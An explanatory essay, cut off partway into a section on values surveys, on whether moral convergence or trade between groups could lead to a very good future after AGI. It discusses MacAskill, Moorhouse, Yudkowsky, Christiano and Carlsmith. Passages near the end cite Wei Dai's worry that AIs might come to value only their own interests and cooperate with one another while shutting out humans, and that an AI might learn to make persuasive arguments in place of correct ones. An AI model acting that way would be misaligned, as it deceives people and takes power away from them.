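# Moral Convergence, Trade and Compromise as Routes to a Good Future After AGI

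## The two hopes and what depends on them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The post-AGI period may bring very fast change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he cofounded, the moral philosopher William MacAskill said he takes seriously the prospect of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities rise very rapidly and new technology follows soon after.

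Much of the discussion of AGI concerns whether humanity will survive it, but a further question is how good the future will be if humanity does. Some people expect it to be very good because reflective people with AI advisers will come to agree on what is good and pursue it. Others expect groups that still disagree to trade and bargain their way to a result they all rate highly. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill examined both hopes in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They expect the people who make society's decisions after AGI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today, and to have AI advisers that reason about ethics better than any human can. They doubt that wealth and advice will be enough to produce agreement, and are more hopeful about trade, though with large reservations.

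### Scoring a future

In the *Better Futures* series, to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) scores each possible future as a fraction of the value of the best feasible one. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Near-term extinction scores zero. A mostly-great future scores at least 50%, and a near-best future, or "eutopia", at least 90%.

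These percentages are defined through lotteries, so a future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of near-term extinction. The method comes from the standard theory of expected utility, and it works only for moral views that rank outcomes and lotteries consistently. Some reasonable views do not, for instance because they hold that some futures cannot be compared. Someone can also rank a lottery above a guaranteed outcome without being committed to choosing it, since they might think it wrong to take such risks on behalf of others.

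On this scale, Moorhouse and MacAskill defend "no easy eutopia", the claim that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, so humanity is unlikely to reach one unless somebody aims at it. They compare the task to a voyage to an uninhabited island. The ship is more likely to arrive if the island is large and close, if the navigation is good, or if the crew can send out several small boats and only some of them need to land. In this comparison, no easy eutopia means that the island is small and far away. Agreement on what is good would correspond to good navigation, and trade to the small boats.

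The case for a small island starts from the idea that a society could sound hard to fault and still lose most of the value open to it through a flaw its members never notice. Suppose a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free, with nature restored and very little suffering anywhere. Their society might still treat digital minds as property, be far too small if more happy lives make the world better, or promote pleasure when knowledge and friendship matter as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as a product of many such factors, which makes high totals rare. A society that scored 90% on each of seven factors would achieve about 48% of the best feasible value, just short of mostly great.

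MacAskill has himself raised the main objection to the "no easy eutopia" view. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate hosted by Toby Tremlett, he imagined a happy civilisation that stays within the solar system for five billion years. Humanity could in principle affect about 10²² stars. If value grows in proportion to size, this civilisation achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible, and a one-in-10²² chance of filling the stars, with extinction otherwise, would be better than having this civilisation for certain. He called that conclusion "wild". The natural way to avoid it is to say that value has an upper limit, which a good civilisation might easily approach. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reply that badness does not plausibly have a matching limit. If good is limited and bad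 is not, even a minuscule chance of a cosmic hell would make human survival bad in expectation. Both positions have implications that are hard to accept, so the "no easy eutopia" view is better treated as a serious working assumption than as an established result.

An outcome can be a small target and still be likely if people aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal yield an aircraft, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. If "no easy eutopia" is true, the chance of a mostly-great future depends on how many people aim for it and how much they can achieve from their position.

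### Full convergence, and partial convergence with trade

Full convergence means that most people with power reach the correct moral view and are moved to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "WAM-convergence", for widespread, accurate and motivational. A society wouldn't qualify if it agreed on a mistaken view, or if it agreed on the right one but people weren't moved to act on it. They ask whether full convergence would happen under "reasonably good conditions", meaning that nothing would prevent a mostly-great future if most people wanted one. An early decision that later generations cannot undo, often called lock-in, would be one such obstacle.

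The motivation has to be to promote the good *de dicto* ("of what is said"), which means promoting whatever turns out to be good. Suppose that Bob asks to speak to the manager. If he has a complaint and will take it to whoever holds the post, he wants to see the manager *de dicto*. But if the manager is a friend of his, and he would lose interest on hearing that somebody else now had the job, he wants to see the manager *de re* ("of the thing itself"). In the same way, a person who does good *de re* cares about a particular cause, such as helping the poor, and would carry on with it after learning that something else was better, whereas a person who wants to promote the good *de dicto* would switch to the better cause.

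Some philosophers find the *de dicto* attitude unattractive, even fetishistic, because it seems to replace the people we ought to care about with an abstraction. MacAskill acknowledges this but thinks the future may need people who have it. If the target is narrow, people devoted to particular causes would hit it only by coincidence.

The idea of a "correct" view may seem to presuppose moral realism, the position that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks or wants. For antirealists, who deny that there are such truths, MacAskill suggests reading "the correct view" as the preferences a person would have after idealised reflection, the process by which their values would develop with full information, ample time and no errors of reasoning. Antirealists can then still ask whether people will converge on the correct view, but each person has their own standard of correctness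 rather than the single standard that realism implies. "Accurate" convergence then means that other people's reflection ends up where one's own would.

The other hope, partial convergence, requires less agreement. Only a minority, weighted by power, reaches the correct moral view and uses most of its resources to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the lower limit for this minority at roughly one person in a million. The minority then relies on moral trade to reach a mostly-great future. A moral trade is an exchange that, by each party's own differing moral view, makes the world better or duties better met. For example, environmentalists might keep the Earth while utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, settle distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the "no easy eutopia" view is true.

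How much such a bargain can achieve depends on what the parties want. Many wants have diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of resources is worth less than the last, and people with such wants may lose little by giving up a galaxy. People with linear preferences, for whom twice the resources are always worth twice as much, lose something of value with every star they give up. They may still find a hybrid good, a single use of resources that scores highly on two or more moral views. They may also share an interest in a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides it. The terms of any deal will reflect each side's disagreement point, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. Bargaining becomes dangerous when one party demands a concession and threatens harm if the other refuses. If the other does refuse and the harm follows, it is called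 an executed threat.

### Where the hopes come from

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed giving a superintelligent AI a goal built around the possibility of convergence. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his words but not help him. The AI would similarly look beyond what people ask for and work out what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

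Yudkowsky did not promise that people's extrapolated wishes would agree. He used the word "spread" for cases where a person's extrapolated wishes become unpredictable, and "muddle" for cases where they contradict themselves. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong and settled preference among 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and confused one among 60%. If the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. He also wanted the AI to require more consensus for steering humanity into a narrow range of futures than for ruling a narrow range out. That rule fits awkwardly with no easy eutopia, because a mostly-great future is the sort of narrow range for which his AI would need the most agreement. The plan could therefore protect humanity from many disasters and still never achieve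 a mostly-great future.

Nine years later, in *Why might the future be good?*, Paul Christiano (2013), who works on AI alignment, separated two stories about why the future might be good. In the first, self-interested people bargain and create a world that is good to live in. In the second, altruists use their influence to make the world good. Christiano put more weight on the second. He thought altruists who held just 1% of resources would still produce most of the future's value, because self-interest gives people little reason to create large populations or to make sure that new minds enjoy their lives.

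Christiano also argued that altruists would gain influence over time. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care about the distant future have a reason to raise more children and to use their political influence for lasting changes. Over a long enough period, selection therefore favours patience, and near-term self-interested preferences die out. He argued that human history shows little of this because parents cannot reliably pass on their values to their children, a limit that machine intelligence could remove. He expected people's long-range values to be fairly similar after reflection. He guessed that a successful bargain among them would produce a future perhaps 10 times worse than one shaped by his own values, and probably not 1,000 times worse.

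The transition is the weak point. When a commenter asked whether people would build machines with stable, altruistic values before competition changed those values, Christiano agreed that he had not addressed the problem. He put the chance of handling it between 50% and 90%. A later reply, *Should we expect the future to be good?*, went further, arguing that even if people with "our" values gain outsized influence, it is unclear whether they would succeed in making the future go well, and that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on a good outcome.

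In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom speculates that philosophy has made slow progress because the human brain is poorly suited to it, and compares celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs. If moral disagreement persists because the reasoning is too hard for humans, a machine that reasons better might settle it. But Bostrom's speculation is about ability, and being able to find an answer does not make anyone want to act on it.

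Many people seem willing to take that further step. A "surprising number" of those who read early drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable, coming to care about it, and bringing it about. MacAskill adds in his summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, that some of the people he has heard this from are quite antirealist about ethics. These are uncounted impressions from conversation and feedback, but they show that some people who think about the long-term future take full convergence seriously. MacAskill and Assadi answer that a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or take steps never to learn it.

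### Why the answer changes priorities

Bostrom also proposed a rule, which he called maxipok, for people who want to do the most good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

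MacAskill and Assadi show what the rule takes for granted by splitting the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. Write P₀ and K₀ for their levels if one does nothing useful, and P₁ and K₁ for their levels if one acts. The action then changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

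The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving future better. Under Maxipok, only the first matters. To show how that can mislead, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. The first term is 0.01 × K₀ and the second is −0.05 × K₀, so following the rule would lose 4% of K₀.

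Maxipok is safe to follow if the second term is always close to zero. Reliable convergence would make it so, because if survivors end up near the best feasible future whatever anyone does today, there is little left to improve. Bostrom mentioned a similar idea, that many civilisations will "asymptote to the optimal track", or draw ever closer to the best course, if they start out good enough. Trade does not support maxipok in the same way. When groups with different values divide up the available resources, the future can be anywhere between worthless and ideal, and a slightly larger share for those with better values makes it slightly better. People who are optimistic because of trade therefore have reason to care about who holds power when the bargaining starts, as well as about survival.

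MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, models the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the future given survival. Survival here includes escaping a permanent takeover by AI systems that create nothing of value. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, figures close to his own views, the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

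| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival (points) | Gain from the best surviving future (points) | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 9 | 1 |

The first three rows use MacAskill's figures, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to people who disagree with him. The fourth row describes a believer in reliable convergence, for whom survival is the larger problem. The fifth describes someone who expects doom. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, told Tremlett's symposium that the risk of extinction this century is about 90% on the default path. With numbers like that, the two problems are equal in size, and MacAskill concedes that his argument does not hold for people who think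 doom is very likely. He notes that most estimates are far lower: about 4% for extinction on the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% in a survey of superforecasters, and 16% for existential catastrophe of any kind from the philosopher Toby Ord.

The table compares the size of each problem but not how much anyone can do about it, and MacAskill regards this omission as the strongest objection to his position. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pressed the objection in the symposium, arguing that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions may fade unless some event locks them in. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, but Mogensen's instinct was that extinction is at least as likely. The future could also have negative value if humanity survives. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* points out that prioritizing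 extinction prevention depends on assuming that survival has a highly positive expected value.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the value of a surviving future at less than 1% of what it might be. Some of the arguments that later went into *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to close to 10%, and analysing them in more depth lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%. Much of the increase came from the prospect of partial convergence with trade. In his summary he writes that this prospect is enough to put the figure "comfortably above 1%", at least if one sets aside the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, which he calls a big caveat. He does not go higher because very rich groups may come to have linear preferences and so gain little from trading, some groups may carry out threats, and a few rulers or an intolerant majority may shut out the best uses of resources.

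These figures are one philosopher's judgement, not the result of a calculation. The revision also changes his priorities less than one might expect. With an 80% chance of survival, the last column of the table would read 396 for a surviving future worth 1%, 76 for one worth 5%, and 36 for one worth 10%.

More depends on which outcomes the 5–10% averages over. An average of 10% could mean a future certain to be middling, or a one-in-ten chance of a near-best future and almost no value otherwise. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about MacAskill and Assadi's paper, argued for something closer to the second. In the commenter's view, most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave less than a tenth of the possible value, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. If so, the chance of an OK outcome in the 80% example is nearer 8%, and someone following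 maxipok would have to work on values and institutions too.

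## Philosophical arguments about where reflection leads

Full convergence requires people who now disagree to reach the same view after a great deal of reflection. Nobody has reflected for the equivalent of thousands of years with superhuman advisers, so arguments about where such reflection would lead have to draw on what philosophers know about moral reasoning, motivation and the nature of value.

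### The case for convergence

Many moral disagreements come from disagreements about facts. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other moral disagreements come from "transparent" errors, mistakes in reasoning that a person recognises once somebody points them out. AI advisers could be very good at correcting both kinds of mistake. Each person might be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each equivalent to millions of years of thought, from different starting points and by different methods. If factual and logical mistakes cause most moral disagreement, people who no longer make them should end up with similar moral views.

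Humans also start from similar places. They evolved as social animals, almost all dislike pain and care about at least some other people, and they can sometimes change one another's minds by argument. Someone deciding whom to trust with great power might care more about whether a candidate will try hard to work out what is right than about the candidate's current opinions. That preference makes sense only if honest effort tends to lead people in a good direction.

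If moral realism is true, there are moral facts for people to converge on. Astronomers in different countries agree about the orbit of Mars because they are all observing the same planet. Moral truths might produce similar agreement if the arguments for the correct view are stronger than those for its rivals, since good reasoners from any background would then tend to reach that view.

OscarD, a commenter in Tremlett's symposium, added more practical reasons to expect convergence. Factory farming continues partly because people would have to give something up to end it, and those who eat animals have a motive to think well of it. OscarD expected opinion everywhere to turn against factory farming once almost nobody eats animals. Global culture is also becoming more uniform, and moral beliefs may follow. People in the far future might be so aware that they could be wrong that they treat their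 moral intuitions as weak evidence and defer to an annual survey of everyone's views. Their intuitions would still differ, but OscarD thought it would be enough if they acted alike.

Deference of this kind would produce agreement, but whether the agreement is worth having depends on whether there are moral truths. If there are, pooling many independent judgements can cancel out individual errors. If there are none, learning that most people value something else does not show a person that they were mistaken. Tremlett also wondered whether the views that win out would be good ones. He suggested that religions which seek converts and forbid the worship of other gods may have outcompeted more tolerant religions, and that moral and political ideologies could do the same.

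### A disagreement that survived the argument

Another exchange in Tremlett's symposium shows what careful argument can and can't do. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, holds that creating happy people does not make the world better, but creating miserable people makes it worse. Mogensen argued against this using four possible outcomes. The numbers give each person's welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

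| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C seem equally good, because they have the same number of people at the same welfare levels. C and D contain the same people and the same total welfare, so a utilitarian should rank D no lower than C, and therefore no lower than B. If B is better than A, then D must be better than A too. But D differs from A only in having an extra happy person, which on St Jules's view is no improvement. So he has to deny that B is better than A, even though B has two happy people in place of a miserable one. Mogensen considers that absurd and concludes that the view is mistaken.

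St Jules found the example "pretty compelling", but took it as a reason to question whether there is any such thing as "the good", a single ranking of outcomes from better to worse. Ethics, he said, is about doing well by individual perspectives and managing the trade-offs between them. The two men agreed on the facts, and each could follow the other's logic. Mogensen's argument showed that several claims cannot all be true, and they gave up different ones. AI advisers could find thousands of such inconsistencies, and people would have to revise something each time, but they might not all revise the same thing.

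### Reflection as a random walk

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction will still be near each other, but if they keep going for 100 miles they may be very far apart. People today have done little moral reflection, which may be the only reason they agree.

The essay also describes reflection as an "at least partially random walk" through a space of possible views. If every step is random, the typical distance between two walkers grows with the square root of the number of steps, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. But if something also pulls the walkers towards a particular point, even weakly, the typical distance eventually stops growing. The image therefore explains well how views could diverge, but it can't show that they will, because people who expect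 convergence believe there is such a pull.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that present agreement is shallower than it looks. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and the absence of pain matter, will support curing diseases. So will someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants, because good health helps people feel pleasure and get what they want. With much better technology, the hedonist might favour a life of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the other person would consider nearly worthless. People may also change themselves while they reflect. Some may remain human, while others upload their minds and modify them, or rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities.

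### If there are moral truths

Moorhouse and MacAskill think full convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, but still far from guaranteed. If moral truths do not depend on what anyone wants, they may differ greatly from what people want. The correct view could strike most people as weird or even alien. People would then be more likely than under antirealism to agree about what is right, but less likely to want to do it.

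The seriousness of this problem depends on how moral belief is connected to motivation. Internalists about moral judgement think the two are necessarily linked, so that anyone who believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat more reluctant to steal. On this view, people who discovered the moral truth would be at least somewhat motivated to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people might therefore choose not to discover it, much as they avoid lectures about how much they ought to give to charity.

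This reply works only for people who suspect what they would learn. Others would come across the truth by accident, and people who already want to promote the good *de dicto* would look for it. Internalism therefore makes it quite likely that some people would act on the correct view, even if most avoided learning it. The motivation might also be weak, since internalists claim only that moral belief motivates people to some degree, and self-interest could easily outweigh that motivation.

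Externalists deny that moral beliefs necessarily motivate people to act on them. On their view, a whole society could agree on the correct morality and carry on as before, just as many people accept that they should give more to charity and still don't. The motivation would have to come from something else, such as upbringing, sympathy or a general wish to do what is right, so full convergence would depend on how common that wish was.

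A realist might question whether the moral truth would be so alien, since realists usually think that human intuitions give some access to it. If it were utterly remote from those intuitions, it would be hard to explain how anyone, including an AI trained on human moral thought, could recognise it. Physicists' acceptance of quantum mechanics, despite its strangeness, gives only limited reason to expect people to accept a strange moral truth, because it did not require physicists to give up their wealth or stop favouring their families.

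People may also refuse to follow reflection wherever it leads, whichever metaethical view is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that politicians tend to choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. People might likewise ask their AI systems to reason within a religion, or on the assumption that only biological humans matter. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would spend the money on strangers, and buy the present anyway. Patient explanation might not persuade such people. The essay compares it to convincing a Sumerian priest of 2500 BCE that online privacy matters. An adviser with years to teach could do better than that, but only if the pupil were willing.

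### If there are no moral truths

If there are no moral truths, what morality requires is closer to what people want, but there is less reason to expect different people to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of the person judging. In its simplest form, one outcome is better than another if and only if you prefer it. Convergence would then be accurate by your standard only if everyone else came to share your present preferences. That is hardly possible, because most people care much more about whether they themselves starve than about whether others do.

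A more sophisticated subjectivist appeals to idealised reflection. Everyone might reach the same conclusions if there were one objectively correct way to reflect, but people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that such objective standards exist. If each person instead reflects in the way they prefer, their conclusions may differ.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call the choices left open "free parameters". Suppose two people are both classical utilitarians, for whom happiness means pleasure. They still have to agree on what pleasure is and which kinds and sizes of brain, or other physical structures, produce it most efficiently. Even if they agree that the right computation is enough to produce a mind, they must choose among a vast range of experiences, including many that nobody has ever had. One might favour intense rapture and the other calm contentment. If there are no facts about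 which experience is better, neither is mistaken, and appealing to the preferences they share as humans would do little to settle the disagreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare expecting them to converge to expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

The disagreement would matter little if each thought the other's favourite experience was 95% as good as their own, but it would matter a great deal if each thought the other's had only a thousandth of the value for the same energy. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker with a doctorate in philosophy, expects differences of the larger kind. In Tremlett's symposium he said that our descendants will face "razor-thin choices" about which computations matter and how much, and that a tiny fraction of possible uses of resources will contain nearly all the value. He doubted that more than a handful of people,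 if any, share his exact values, and feared that even he might not share them in a year. He half-seriously suggested that his best option might be to have himself frozen, in the hope that somebody would later upload his brain with its values locked in.

John guessed that people in general have about a 2.4-in-a-million chance of converging on what is right by his standard. Almost all of that came from a one-in-10,000 chance that some kind of moral or religious realism he doesn't understand is true. He multiplied this by a 20% chance that conditions would allow convergence, a 30% chance that it would happen before other values were locked in, and a 40% chance that it would strongly motivate people. MacAskill then asked him about people who might share his values closely enough. John allowed a one-in-30 chance that well-informed hedonists of a certain kind would agree, and guessed that one in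 20 members of the elite might become hedonists of that kind. On those figures, people with his values would control about one part in 600 of all resources in expectation. He had earlier valued a spacefaring future at one-millionth of what is possible, so a single guess about free parameters could change his outlook by a factor of more than a thousand.

MacAskill remarked that he always expects subjectivists to hold views like John's, and that they never do. John suggested two ways subjectivists might explain their optimism. They could argue, in the spirit of Kant, that all humans value roughly the same process of reasoning and that this process has definite conclusions. John rejects both claims. The other possible explanation is that human values may be definite only for familiar, earthly things, about which people mostly agree. That would explain why people get along now, but it offers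 little guidance about which new kinds of mind to create.

### How quickly disagreements add up

Moorhouse and MacAskill list sources of disagreement other than happiness, including which theory of welfare is correct, whether anything besides welfare matters, how to trade different goods against each other, and the exact mathematical form of any diminishing returns. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mostly-great future depends on eight independent questions and that 80% of people answer each one correctly. About 17% (0.8⁸) would then get all eight right. For half of people to do so, about 92% would have to answer each question correctly.

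The answers might not be independent, because people who share a general approach to ethics tend to agree on many questions. If the answers were perfectly correlated, the same 80% of people would be right about everything. In between, suppose half the population answers all eight questions from a general outlook, so that 80% of this half get every answer right and the rest get every answer wrong, while the other half answers each question independently. The correlation between any two answers is then 0.5, and about 48% of people get everything right. Correlation would help less if people shared a mistaken outlook, because they would then make the same mistakes.

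The illustration also assumes that a single wrong answer would ruin the future. If a future could still be mostly great with one answer wrong, about 50% of people would qualify even if their answers were independent. In MacAskill's model, value is a product of factors, so mistakes add up quickly, but a single mistake does not necessarily ruin the future.

Partial convergence is much easier. Even 17% is far above Moorhouse and MacAskill's lower limit of one in a million. With 80% agreement on each question, it would take 62 independent questions for the share of people who agree on all of them to fall below that limit. But a question such as which experience is best has an enormous number of possible answers, so agreement could be much lower. If only a tenth of people agreed on each question, six questions would reduce the share to one in a million.

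Partial convergence might therefore be enough, depending on what people want it to achieve. St Jules told Tremlett's symposium that he expects people to agree that unnecessary suffering is bad and worth preventing when doing so requires little sacrifice, unless some early decision locks in other values. He also expects lasting disagreement on population ethics, the nature of welfare, attitudes to risk, the value of untouched nature, and which beings are conscious. Agreement about suffering could prevent some terrible futures, but it would not bring people close to agreeing on the best one.

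### Whether idealised values are well defined

The argument so far has assumed that each person's reflection has a definite end point, even if the end points differ. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), an essay that Moorhouse and MacAskill cite, gives reasons to doubt this. A machine with one fixed goal, such as making paperclips, would not need to idealise its values, because they are already clear. Humans have conflicting desires, habits and intuitions, which the idealising procedure is supposed to turn into coherent values. But if there is no independent truth about value, nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it gives the right answer.

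One option is to ask what a person would want with full information. Carlsmith points out that anyone who knew everything would be very strange. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrored machines running a computation that present-day Joe cannot understand. Present-day Joe would rather have a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or his values may have become alien, and further facts would not settle which of these happened.

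Where reflection leads could also depend on the path it takes. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the book might regard it as brainwashing, but would see it as a revelation after reading it. Choosing whether to include the book in the reflection procedure would therefore favour either the altruist's current values or the egoism it produces.

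Another option is to use whatever procedure the person already favours, but many people have no settled view about how they should reflect. Telling them to choose by the best method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to vote under the best rule. This option would also rule out criticism of people's current opinions about reflection. St Jules, for example, expects to keep his view about creating happy people because it is one of his strongest intuitions, and he would give up conflicting intuitions first. Someone who cared more about simple theories might reflect just as carefully and drop the intuition.

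The remaining option is to use the procedure that one's idealised self would choose. This is circular, and far too many procedures would pass the test. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing, because it taught them to love paperclips.

Carlsmith allows that many procedures for reflection might lead to similar places, or at least agree on some things. For example, he thinks few of his possible selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. But he concludes that people will sometimes have to create their values by choosing them, because there is nothing to discover. If he is right, two people could have the same information, reason equally well and still choose differently. The same problem affects the antirealist version of accurate convergence, because there may be no single place where a person's reflection would end. That could make agreement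 a little easier, since others are more likely to reach an end point someone would be content with if there are many of them.

### Three scenarios

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three scenarios for what might happen under good conditions. In the first, almost no beings with different preferences converge, humans included. In the second, humans generally converge with each other, but generally not with aliens or AIs. In the third, a reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs all converge.

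Moorhouse and MacAskill consider human-only convergence less plausible than the other two, though many people believe in it. If the target is very narrow, the preferences that humans share are too vague to lead them all to it. Something about the world itself would have to lead them there. It might be the strength of the arguments for the correct view, or value might be evident in experience, so that anyone who has a good experience is inclined to believe that it is good. Whatever it is, it would probably lead other minds there too, because it would be odd for it to work on all humans, who differ so much from one another, but not on anyone else.

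One objection to this argument is that where moral reflection leads may depend on where it starts. Humans are far more alike than minds in general, so they might mostly start close enough together to reach the same views, while other minds reach different ones. Another objection is that some minds may lack the experiences needed to recognize what is valuable. If people learn what is valuable by experiencing it, an AI that has no experiences could not learn it that way, and we would expect only humans to converge. The argument also depends on "no easy eutopia", the claim that only a narrow range of possible futures is very good. If that range is actually wide, shared human preferences may be specific enough to lead to a future within it.

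Human-only convergence also has problems. People who upload and redesign their minds could leave the human catchment, and the catchment may not include all humans to begin with. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention versions in which only members of one nation, religion or moral tradition converge. AI systems that learned from human writing, on the other hand, might start inside the catchment. According to *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad, programme director for Safeguarded AI at the British research agency ARIA, thinks some AI systems are already "in basin", meaning that their further reflection is more likely than not to benefit humanity and all other beings. Humans and AIs could then converge because of their common starting point, while aliens reached different views.

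Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence will happen, partly because they think people can do more good in that scenario than by seeking power for themselves in a world without convergence. MacAskill adds that he would probably care more about what happens on a cosmic scale if broad convergence were true. These are reasons to give the scenario more weight in decisions, but they do not make it more likely.

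### Agreeing on selfishness, or not agreeing at all

Reflection could also lead everyone to the same theory but leave them wanting different things. Wei Dai, who writes about AI and metaethics, worries that humans and AIs may both conclude that they should value only their own interests and cooperate with other powerful agents for strategic reasons. If humans had already handed power to AIs, the AIs would cooperate with each other and have no reason to include humans. He also finds it plausible that people will end up wanting to stimulate their own pleasure directly, or to live among artificial friends in virtual reality. He doesn't want this now because he may yet discover something better, and because he could do it for longer and more safely once he has more resources, but both reasons could eventually disappear.

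Dai was replying to someone who hoped that AIs with human-like social instincts would reach good values through reflection. This person agreed that cooperation does not require friendship or compassion, but thought that almost anyone would regard a future without them as bad, and doubted that reflection would change this view. If so, it matters a great deal whether an AI starts out with those instincts. Dai added that if moral realism is true, an AI's ability to find moral truths and be moved by them would matter more than those instincts. He doubted that developers could count on this ability, because nobody yet understands what good philosophical reasoning is, and an AI might learn to make persuasive arguments instead of correct ones.

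In *Societal and technological progress as sewing...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption behind the hope for convergence, which is that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing. They call this the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. In their view, people who accept the axiom treat moral disagreement as a mistake that better reasoning would correct. They prefer to treat disagreement as a lasting result of different interests, histories and ways of life. Leibo and most of his coauthors work at Google DeepMind, though they were giving their own opinions.

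Communities differ over whether experiments, logical deduction, sacred texts, the wisdom of elders or group discussion can justify a belief. In their most direct challenge, Leibo and colleagues argue that these standards are themselves cultural norms, so people cannot simply appeal to reason to settle their moral differences. They also doubt that people can tell which of their own culture's rules are essential to cooperation and which are arbitrary, since breaking either kind brings the same punishment. Two people may therefore disagree about what would count as correcting an error, which adds to the free parameters in idealisation.

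The geometric comparison shows at most that one can reason consistently without assuming convergence. It doesn't show whether people would in fact converge, which Leibo and colleagues say researchers should study empirically. They cite disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think, but the people involved had nothing like the advice or time that optimists have in mind. They also accept that better information and discussion could resolve some disputes, which is in tension with their refusal to assume convergence on any kind of question.

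Leibo and colleagues borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who likened moral progress to sewing a huge, many-coloured quilt. The stitches are courts, legislatures, property rules and habits of compromise, which hold different communities together without requiring them to share values. The main task, on this approach, is to help people who disagree live together. Such institutions could keep the peace and protect minorities, but they do not aim at the best feasible future. If "no easy eutopia" is true, getting close to that future would still require some people who want it and can bargain for it.

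## The historical record and surveys of values

Past changes in moral views are one guide to whether those views will converge. Two centuries ago slavery was legal in much of the world and hardly any women could vote. Today no government openly defends slavery, and most dictatorships claim to be democratic. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say this pretence would have looked bizarre 200 years ago. They also count civil rights and sexual ethics among the areas where prevailing views have improved. If better education and more careful reasoning led people to these views, AI advisers might take the process much further.

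### Measuring values across countries

The main statistical evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which an international network of social scientists has run since 1981. By 2007 it had covered 97 societies with 88% of the world's population, according to *Values Change the World*, the survey's brochure on its first five waves. In each country, a local organisation interviews a representative sample face to face, using a translation of the same core questionnaire. Interviewers ask, for example, whether divorce or homosexuality can be justified, or which qualities children should learn. Each wave uses a new sample, so the survey tracks change in countries, not in individuals.

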